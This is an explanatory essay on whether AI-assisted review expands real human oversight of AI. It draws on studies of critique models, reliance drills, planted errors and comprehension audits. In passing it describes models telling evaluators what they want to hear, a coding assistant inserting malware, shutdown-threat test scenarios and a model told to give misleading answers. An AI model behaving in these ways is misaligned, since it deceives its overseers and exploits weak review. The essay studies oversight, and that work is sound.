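# Does AI-assisted evaluation expand human oversight of AI, or only the amount of work approved?

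## What does it mean to add oversight capacity?

AI-assisted evaluation means judging a piece of AI work with help from another AI system, or another copy of the same one, that critiques, summarises or checks the work. The AI system that helps is the *assistant*, and the human who gives the verdict is the *reviewer*. Companies that build AI use this kind of evaluation to train their models, test them for dangerous behaviour, and review the code and research the models produce. Ordinary software teams now use it too. In a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, 47% of engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

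Some researchers hold that AI-assisted evaluation lets humans oversee more AI work, and harder AI work, than they could alone. Others hold that it mostly lets humans approve more work, while the overseeing passes to an assistant whose reliability nobody has established.

### Why AI development needs human judgement

If a program can check an AI's answer, developers can train on the result without a human verdict. No such program exists for most of what people want from AI, such as a helpful reply or a fair summary, so developers rely on human opinion. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Raters compare the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons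 to predict which outputs people will like. Developers then train the first model further towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The method is attractive because rating an answer takes less time than writing one. But it trains the model towards what raters approve of, and approval reflects quality only where raters can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) calls this a fundamental limitation. It gives finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper as examples of work that people would struggle to evaluate, and adds that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

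AI has since taken over much of the rating. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that when a lab rewards a model for behaving well, AI usually evaluates the behaviour by comparing the model's actions with a written "spec" or "constitution". People still have to judge what the document should require and whether the AI evaluator applies it sensibly.

Safety testing has changed in the same way. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 statement and is now a researcher at Anthropic, describes Anthropic's main test of good behaviour. An auditing agent puts the model under test into a scenario, such as facing imminent shutdown unless it harms someone, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate judge model then scores the transcript. Claude, Anthropic's own model, does most of the transcript reading, though Leike stresses that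 people can still read and understand the transcripts when they choose to.

Someone has to decide what the results of such testing mean, and this may be the hardest judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers cannot safely put an advanced model in a situation where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They instead run proxy tests, such as honesty evaluations, and judge how far the results carry over to such situations. The paper classes this as a hard-to-supervise task because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

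### Why there is so little of it

Review used to keep up with production without anyone planning for it. Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in moments, but people read no faster than before. A lab that doubles its computing power can run roughly twice as many agents, but it has no comparable way to double the hours its experts have for reading and thinking. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), doing the work now takes almost no human time, and human code review has become a bottleneck.

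Human supervision does not scale easily, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), because an agent can act faster than a person can review and can work outside the reviewer's expertise. Research on supervising AI whose work is too plentiful or too hard for unaided humans is called *scalable oversight*, and its two best-known definitions differ in which of these problems they emphasize. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as making good use of limited human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues framed it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

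In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) think the amount of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

### Critique, summary and automated checking

An assistant can help a reviewer in three ways. A *critique* points to possible flaws. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify all of it, but if a second AI picks out a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a lawyer can judge the complaint quickly. A *summary* replaces a long text with a short one. OpenAI trained a model to summarise books and had it summarise chapters too, so that raters who had not read a book could judge the summary of the whole. *Automated checking* tests the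 work and reports the result. It includes ordinary software tests and AI judges that compare each output with a list of requirements.

Critiques, summaries and checks each leave the reviewer exposed to different errors. She can verify a flaw that a critique points out, but the critique doesn't help her find flaws the assistant missed. She can't tell what a summary leaves out unless she reads the original. A passed check covers only what it was built to test.

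In practice the three occur together, as in the code review service that Anthropic launched in March 2026. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a fault. The agent writes the fix and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the shared code. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for the service, several reviewing agents then examine the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step checks every suspected bug against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity, and posts them as comments on the relevant lines, with a summary on top. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25. Its outcome is always neutral, so by default it neither approves nor blocks the change. A human chooses what to read and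 then approves the change.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which AI review clearly helped. A one-line change to a live service looked like the routine kind that normally gets a quick approval. The assistant flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's login system. The engineer fixed it and later said they would not have caught the problem alone. Across Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The last figure measures false alarms, so it doesn't show how many flaws the assistant and the engineer both missed.

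A human's approval on a pull request looks the same whether the engineer read the whole change and weighed the comments or only saw that the assistant found no issues.

### Throughput and real oversight capacity

Two quantities help distinguish these cases. *Throughput* is the number of pieces of work that receive a verdict in a given time, regardless of the verdict's quality. *Real oversight capacity* is the amount of work in a given time on which the review would catch serious flaws without relying on unchecked trust in the assistant. Multiplying throughput by the *detection rate*, the share of flawed pieces that the review catches, gives a rough estimate of real oversight capacity.

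An example with invented numbers shows how much oversight and the amount of work approved can diverge. Suppose 5% of all changes contain a serious flaw. A team reviews 100 changes a week without help and catches 60% of the serious flaws. It then adopts an assistant and reviews 300 a week. Each change now gets a third of the attention, so suppose that people catch only 10% of the serious flaws the assistant misses. The combined detection rate then depends on how many serious flaws the assistant finds. If it finds 60% of them, the rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. If it finds only trivial flaws, the rate is 10%.

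| Per week | No assistant | Assistant finds 60% of serious flaws | Assistant finds only trivial flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that receive a verdict | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 64% | 10% |
| Throughput × detection rate | 60 | 192 | 30 |
| Seriously flawed changes approved | 2 | 5.4 | 13.5 |

Throughput triples in both assisted cases, but real capacity roughly triples in one and halves in the other. The team's log of approvals would look much the same either way, so to find out which case it is in, the team has to test the assistant on flaws it already knows about from another source. Until it does, it is taking even the good result on trust. And in the good case, the number of serious flaws that get through still more than doubles, because so much more work goes through.

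Bodkin and colleagues found a pattern resembling this drift in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share that got a formal human review held at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per line of code fell by roughly half. Fewer comments do not necessarily mean less understanding, and the researchers treat the comment rate only as a proxy for attention.

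### Why the difference matters for the speed of AI

If people must review each step in AI development before the next one begins, review limits how fast development can go. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that have not sped up. If human review takes a fifth of the time in a development cycle and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the cycle can run at most five times faster. If an AI assistant also halves the time spent on review, the cycle can run up to ten times faster.

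Many people want human oversight to limit AI development. A 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Pachocki writes that confidence in safety has to constrain AI scaling, and that he expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. Both positions assume that a human approval, or a lab's confidence, provides information about the work.

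Faster review raises the ceiling whether the assistant helps people find flaws sooner or leads them to stop looking. In the second case, the limit on development is gone, even though the rule requiring human approval is still in force and everyone is complying with it. Nobody had to decide to lift the limit, and a lab under pressure to ship has little reason to investigate because it wanted faster review.

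### The two positions

Optimists start from the observation that finding a flaw is often much harder than confirming one. OpenAI argued in a 2022 statement that evaluating AI safety research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with assistance, so people could hand most of the production to AI and concentrate on review. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an essay by a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, gives the example of a coding assistant that slips malware into a user's program. Finding the situations in which it does this takes a long search, but checking a case is easy once someone has found it. An assistant that specialises in the search can therefore turn computing power into something a person can understand, without being generally smarter than the system it examines. As evidence, the essay cites a small specialised model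 that explained the inner workings of neural networks better than the much larger GPT-4. The author would judge an assistant by whether people can answer probing questions about the overseen system after using it.

On this view, assistance lets people judge what they could not judge before. For example, the lawyer could not have reviewed the contract at all without assistance.

The sceptic replies that the lawyer has reviewed only a few lines. She trusts the thousands of other pages because the assistant flagged no problems in them, so her trust has moved from the system that drafted the contract to the system that read it. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Bowkis and colleagues add a reason to expect the lack of flags to be misleading. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't, so the remaining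 errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. The result could be a safety assessment that is compelling and badly wrong, even if no AI involved is trying to deceive anyone.

Neither side denies the other's main fact. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that assistance could amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, and Shah and colleagues warn of *over-reliance*, where a rater who gets a persuasive explanation along with the answer simply defers. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what serious flaws are like. If most of them sit in a particular place that an assistant can point to, as in the contract, the optimist has the stronger case. But an assistant would have no single line to point to in the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Every finding in them is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because somebody counted findings that share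 an assumption as independent.

### More quality per hour

On a more modest reading, an assistant adds oversight capacity if it allows better oversight for the same human hours, or equally good oversight for fewer. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that discussions of the subject focus too much on an extremely powerful AI whose actions no human could ever understand. He thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could understand given enough time. Nobody has enough time to do this for all of them, so a company has to decide how much human effort to spend per action, and that amount determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can catch.

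"Understand" has a limited sense here. The reviewer of a bug fix needs to know how good the fix is and whether it opens a security hole, but she doesn't need to know what the best possible fix would be.

Shlegeris grants that some actions could be too subtle to detect on any budget, which would make overseeing them impossible, not just too expensive. But he finds it implausible that the first really consequential AI systems will be so far ahead of people that spending a project's whole budget on examining one dangerous action would fail to expose it.

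If a person could understand any single change given a week, the dispute between optimist and sceptic is measurable. A team can pick a few changes at random, spend a week on each without the assistant, and count what the quick assisted reviews missed. This check is unavailable for work that people couldn't understand in any amount of time, so the case for trusting the assistant on that work has to rest on other evidence.

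## How can understanding be told apart from approval?

If 95% of the work a reviewer receives is sound and she approves everything without reading it, 95% of her verdicts are correct, but she catches none of the errors. If the share of sound work rises to 99%, so does her accuracy, though she still hasn't read any of it.

Accuracy is still the usual measure of success. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers of AI agents largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Research on AI advice often has a similar gap. Some studies measure only whether a human and an AI together reach better answers than the human alone (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025), a test that a person can pass by copying a good assistant.

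### Detection, reliance and calibration

The detection rate counts only the flawed pieces, so the reviewer who approves everything scores zero. But once she has an assistant, the rate no longer shows which of them found the flaws. The team also needs to measure *independent detection*, the share of flaws the assistant misses that the human catches. If independent detection is zero, the same flaws would get through without the human.

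*Under-reliance*, the opposite of over-reliance, means ignoring the assistant when it is right. The simplest measure of over-reliance is how often people accept incorrect advice, but this also counts cases they would have got wrong anyway. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines someone as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone.

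To apply that definition, researchers need to know what people would have done without the advice. One method is to ask for a decision first, then show the advice and see who switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to calculate "relative self-reliance", which reflects how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. This comes close to measuring independent detection, but it probably overstates how well reviewers do in practice, because the procedure makes them form their own opinion first. Someone hurrying through hundreds of changes may never do so.

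The other method compares people who have the assistant with people who don't. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind with people who checked facts in AI-written sentences, as reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They split the results for 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence by whether its verdict was right.

| What people saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong |
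|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence plus the assistant's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Across all 280 sentences, people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did not do significantly better than people with no help. The assistant helped on some sentences and misled people on others, but a lab that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that it had no effect.

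*Calibration* is how well an assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated assistant is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Jain and colleagues ran their assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. This measure tracked the assistant's accuracy fairly well. Calibration helps a reviewer decide where to spend her time, but it can't help her with mistakes the assistant makes confidently. A team can also measure it only on work for which it already has the right answers.

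### A thousand pieces of work

Suppose a team produces 1,000 pieces of work in a week and 50 of them are flawed. A reviewer working alone has time to check 100, which include five of the flawed ones, and she catches four. She then gets an assistant that catches 60% of flawed pieces and raises no false alarms. She can now pass judgement on all 1,000 simply by following it.

| | Alone | Following the assistant |
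|---|---|---|
| Pieces judged | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flaws caught | 4 | 30 |
| Flawed pieces approved | 1 | 20 |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 99% | 98% |
| Flawed share of approved work | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Independent detection | Does not apply | 0% |

Throughput rises tenfold and the number of flaws caught rises 7.5-fold. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what the team used to do with the other 900 pieces. If the team shipped them unreviewed, the number of flaws that get out each week falls from 46 to 20, a large improvement even though the reviewer contributes nothing to it. If the team held everything back until a human approved it, the number rises from one to 20.

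In both cases her signature now shows only that the assistant flagged no problem, and a colleague who sees it on one of the 20 flawed pieces has a reason not to check it again. When the 900 pieces had no signature, everyone could see that nobody had checked them.

The arrangement also hides any decline in the assistant's ability to catch mistakes. Say the team switches to a new coding model whose mistakes are subtler, and the assistant now catches only 20% of them. The number of flags falls from 30 a week to 10, which looks as if the work has improved. The reviewer never examines work the assistant passes, so she can't discover that the assistant is missing a larger share of the mistakes.

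She could instead accept the 30 flags and spend her week on 100 pieces picked at random from the 970 that the assistant passed. About two of these would be flawed, and at her usual rate she would catch one or two. That hardly changes the total, and independent detection rises only to about 8%. But the team could then estimate what the assistant misses. It would need to pool results from several weeks, because she would find nothing in about one week in five.

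### Planted errors

Random checks are slow to find flaws when flaws are rare, so testers can plant some. Hunter and colleagues call this a *reliance drill*. An organisation discreetly puts mistakes into the AI advice its staff receive, and staff pass if they recognise and reject them. A tester can edit the advice by hand or secretly instruct the model to mislead. Given such an instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini gave a wrong answer, with a plausible explanation, to a medical question it usually got right. Many companies already run a similar exercise by sending their employees fake scam emails.

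In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians would catch errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients. The physicians received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They could edit each draft before sending it. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reports. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe. A survey of their opinions would have suggested that the review was working.

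Errors may be harder to catch in real conditions. More than a fifth of those drafts were wrong, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it gets rarer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that researchers have found this effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. If the effect carries over to reviewing AI work, reviewers will get worse at spotting flaws as the AI makes fewer of them.

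Airports have long used planted errors. Their systems project images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage, reveal that an image was fake as soon as the screener detects it, and identify screeners who need retraining. Becker and colleagues tested whether planting also improves detection. Students searched screens full of letters for a rare T or O, and one of the two appeared in 80% of the planted trials. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance.

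Searching for letters is very different from reviewing code or research. Still, the result suggests that a team that regularly plants one kind of bug will get better at finding that kind, and its test scores will overstate how well it finds the rest. The team can also plant only errors it has thought of, so its tests could easily miss the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which reviewers don't know to look for. Realism is also a problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some of the airport images look artificial, and a screener who spots a bad fake hasn't shown that she would spot a real gun.

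Drills can also do damage. Hunter and colleagues would never run one in live nuclear command, and they warn that drills elsewhere may make staff anxious or lead them to reject good advice or use AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

Regulators will have to decide whether they want this kind of evidence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' capacities and limitations. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to test this. An inspector could use a checklist, asking for example whether the overseer has had training and knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, but an overseer could pass and still miss faulty outputs. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and record whether they notice such outputs.

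### Prediction and unaided explanation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between having the relevant information, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. A reviewer can miss an error because any of these is lacking, and the miss alone doesn't show which. To check interpretation, a tester can ask the reviewer to predict what the system will do in a case she hasn't seen, and then run the case. The tester can compare her prediction with the result instead of judging how convincing she sounded.

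Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example, drafted with an AI model, of a team that built a tool to run many training experiments and automatically pass on the model with the best score. The team lead's colleagues have reviewed every change to the tool, and the lead explains its design well. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, the lead says the tool leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague then looks at the code and finds that the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An experiment that broke down could therefore beat one that finished, and the lead doesn't know whether this has ever happened.

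The auditor found the gap only by asking a follow-up question, which is an argument for a live examination over a written form. Bodkin and colleagues also want people to answer without AI help. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that finding an explanation clear is not enough to show that someone understands it. A reviewer who has just read the assistant's summary may find it clear and repeat it fluently, including its errors.

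How much should she be able to explain? Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum that they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. It is the least understanding that a person in a given role needs in order to do three things:

- check an output beyond whether it looks plausible
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure
- recognise when the work has gone outside safe limits and someone else needs to step in

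Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. The threshold is lower than the skill needed to do the job by hand. A software engineer may forget a language's syntax, but she has to know what must always hold true in the program, how it can fail and why it was designed that way. Lin and colleagues suggest testing her without assistance, for instance by having her diagnose a deliberately inserted bug. One sign that she has fallen below the threshold is that she debugs only by handing the problem back to the AI.

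Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly. While the assistant works, it makes up for what the person no longer knows, so the loss only shows when something unusual goes wrong. A sudden collapse is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring a threshold in any job. Their definition of the threshold amounts to "enough understanding for oversight to be meaningful", which doesn't help to locate it. They reply that the concept is abstract on purpose and that each field has to work out its own version. The threshold can therefore guide what to test, but it doesn't yet specify how much understanding is enough.

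### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, in which outside experts examine the people responsible for a piece of AI research and development, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the lab trains its models. The audit has a pass mark, and there are consequences for missing it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

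The auditors choose what to audit partly at random and partly by looking for warning signs, such as a jump in a team's output. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting is like a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after the work was finished, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

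| Depth required | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The internals of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

The lowest tier makes the audit feasible, since no expert can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. But it also means the audit requires the least understanding of the part of the system where dangerous behaviour would originate.

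A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. A team fails if it has even one critical gap in knowledge. It must then stop developing that piece of work, and the lab must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on it until the team shows the auditors that it has fixed the problem. The pause stays in force during an appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

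A fairly small random sample of projects is enough to detect a general loss of understanding in an organisation. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only half, the first lab would need about 35 audits instead of 17.

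Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take 150 hours of lab staff's time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. Each audit would therefore take around 45 hours of an expert's time and about seven hours of the lab's. That is a small demand on the lab, but few people outside the leading labs know enough to question their researchers.

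Nobody has yet tried the procedure, and the paper calls its grading criteria immature. It also acknowledges that a pilot in which every team did well would be hard to interpret, because either the staff understood their work or the audit failed to reveal that they didn't. Auditors who depend on a lab for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and labs in a race may weaken the rules. As a remedy, the paper prefers that governments require the audits and that someone other than the lab choose the auditors.

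A more basic limit is that a team can understand its work and still be wrong. In another fictional case, an engineer reruns a test that gave an odd result, reports only the second run, and admits under questioning that she can't justify leaving out the first. She still passes the audit. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as an error of scientific judgement rather than a failure to understand. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the team behind a badly wrong safety assessment could also pass if its members knew exactly how they had reached their conclusion. Comprehension audits would therefore need to be used alongside tests of detection.

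### Is a team's understanding enough?

An obvious objection to all these tests is that they require a level of understanding people never had. No single engineer understands all of an operating system or an airliner, yet society relies on both.

This is a sound argument against examining individuals on everything, and the people who propose the tests accept it. An audited team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately. Lin and colleagues want future research to treat cognitive integrity as a property of groups as well as individuals. Zhu and colleagues say a group has collective understanding when its members know different things, can find and combine the right expertise, can examine disagreements, and can keep all this up as people come and go. An answer stored in a repository is not enough if nobody can connect it to the problem at hand.

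The objection is weaker as a defence of approving work that nobody understands, because in a large system built by people, someone usually understood each part when they wrote it. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar recalls an old distinction between living and dead programs. A program is alive while the people who know why it was written the way it was are still around, though a dead program can still run perfectly well. When agents write the code, there may never have been such a person, so the team may have no such knowledge to pool.

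Dead programs existed before AI. Companies have long run software whose programmers left years ago, and Bodkin and colleagues allow for this by giving a team time to relearn what a departing expert knew, such as two months for an important system. But nobody has run comprehension audits on teams that work without AI to find out how common the problem was, and the proposed pilot doesn't include such teams. If a third of AI-assisted teams failed the audit, it would be hard to say how much of the problem was new.

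Even so, the lab would have learned that a third of its teams couldn't explain what they had approved. That might be acceptable for some work, such as a theorem with a machine-checked proof. But it would be a good reason to pause on a tool that decides which model other teams will use next, even if human-only teams had done no better.

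## Do AI-written critiques help people find errors?

Much of the experimental evidence that AI-written critiques help people find errors comes from two OpenAI studies, published in 2022 and 2024. In both, researchers trained a model to criticise AI-written answers, showed its critiques to paid raters and measured what the raters found. Those models were far weaker than today's, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The study designs still matter because they tested how critiques help the people who read them, which much of the later work on critics doesn't test.

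### Flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used a task that people could do without help, which was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One text is about a quiet king whom the narrator finally calls "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

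To create training data, people wrote summaries, critiques and improved summaries. They also judged whether each summary contained a flaw and whether each critique was helpful. OpenAI then trained one model to imitate all of these tasks. The same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, so the critic was no more capable than the summarizer.

In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good summaries, and from people who deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw.

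Raters with critiques reported about 50% more flaws than raters working alone, and they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27%. The planted-flaw result is more convincing, because a rater who accepts a plausible but mistaken critique reports more flaws without finding the planted one. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of complaints valid when raters had critiques and 73% when they didn't, so the critiques don't seem to have made raters much more gullible. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

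The model supplied most of the critiques that assisted raters reported. They adopted about as many of its critiques as unassisted raters wrote from scratch, and edited only 15% of those they adopted. Since assisted raters reported half again as many critiques in total, they must have written only about half as many of their own as unassisted raters did. They may have searched less hard, or the model may already have listed some of the flaws they would have found.

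Assistance helped people find more flaws per summary, but it didn't save them time. The whole task took at most about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that success on such an easy task might not carry over to harder ones.

Saunders and colleagues also tested models of five sizes. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to critique their own summaries improved even faster. This matters to optimists because it suggests that critics could keep up with the systems they check. The researchers were more cautious, because the trend was less clear on four artificial tasks and they couldn't say whether it would hold if developers trained both the writer and the critic by reinforcement learning. Raters decided which critiques were helpful, so the measure leaves out any flaw that people fail to recognise even when a critique describes it.

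### Flaws a model detects but doesn't explain

A critique can help only with flaws that the model describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore tested whether their model was better at identifying bad answers than at explaining what was wrong with them. They had it write two answers to the same question, used three different methods to choose between them, and compared the quality of the chosen answers.

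| Ability tested | How the researchers picked an answer |
|---|---|
| Generating | At random |
| Discriminating | The model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and they took the one with the lower estimate |
| Critiquing | The model criticised each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they took the answer with the less serious flaw |

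If a model picks better answers by discriminating than by critiquing, its estimates contain information that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap on summaries, and it was about the same at every model size. On the artificial tasks, discriminating did better on logic puzzles, but critiquing did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

The gap on summaries suggests that a model may detect flaws it leaves out of its critiques. But the estimates could also rest on irrelevant clues, such as the writing style of a rater whose summaries tend to be poor. In that case, there would be no unstated critique to draw out.

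McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, revisited the question with a later OpenAI critic. They trained separate models to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that such predictions are a poor measure of what a model "knows".

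### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family, and they trained it with RLHF, using the same pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. The procedure had four steps:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT so that it contains a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if she had caught it in review. She has a critic at hand and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
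2. She ranks three AI-written critiques of the altered code alongside her own description. Because she planted the bug, she can easily tell which critiques found it.
3. The researchers train a reward model on these rankings and use it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.
4. When the critic is in use, a search procedure repeatedly makes it quote a piece of the code and comment on it, and continues from the best-scoring attempts. It then chooses among 28 candidate critiques, adding a bonus to the reward model's score for each quoted passage.

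Longer critiques catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. By changing the bonus, the researchers could choose how many false alarms to accept.

Because the bugs were planted, people judging the critiques already knew what was wrong with the code. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less often, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse. The method therefore relied on known errors, although it was meant for work that people struggle to judge.

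As with human reviewers, the choice of planted bugs also affected which errors CriticGPT reported. Before the researchers added the search step, it learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

The contractors who reviewed code without help had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of around fifty minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They think some people could outperform the models, but the contractors in the study were the people OpenAI was paying to rate its training data.

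Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. However, someone had already caught each of these errors, so they were easier than average for people to spot.

To look for errors that people had missed, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of it wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered its rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques in a separate exercise, they rated only 6% that poorly.

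This is good evidence that the critic found problems people had overlooked, but the comparison probably exaggerates how many. The second look covered only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique can lower a rating even if it is wrong. OpenAI's research summary *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems the model had invented.

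Only one experiment, a smaller one, scored people's final judgements against a known answer. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and couldn't run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many attempts to find each pair of solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. A modern critic with more computing power might do much better.

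### What the human added

McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft of their review. The resulting critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unassisted contractors.

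This pattern arose because contractors mostly filtered the critic's claims. They often kept a comment from its draft unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. Filtering is useful because a false alarm can lead someone to change a correct answer or waste an engineer's time, but it does little to catch errors the critic missed.

An experiment outside OpenAI found the same weakness. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review small programs with planted problems. The developers worked without help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem.

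| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

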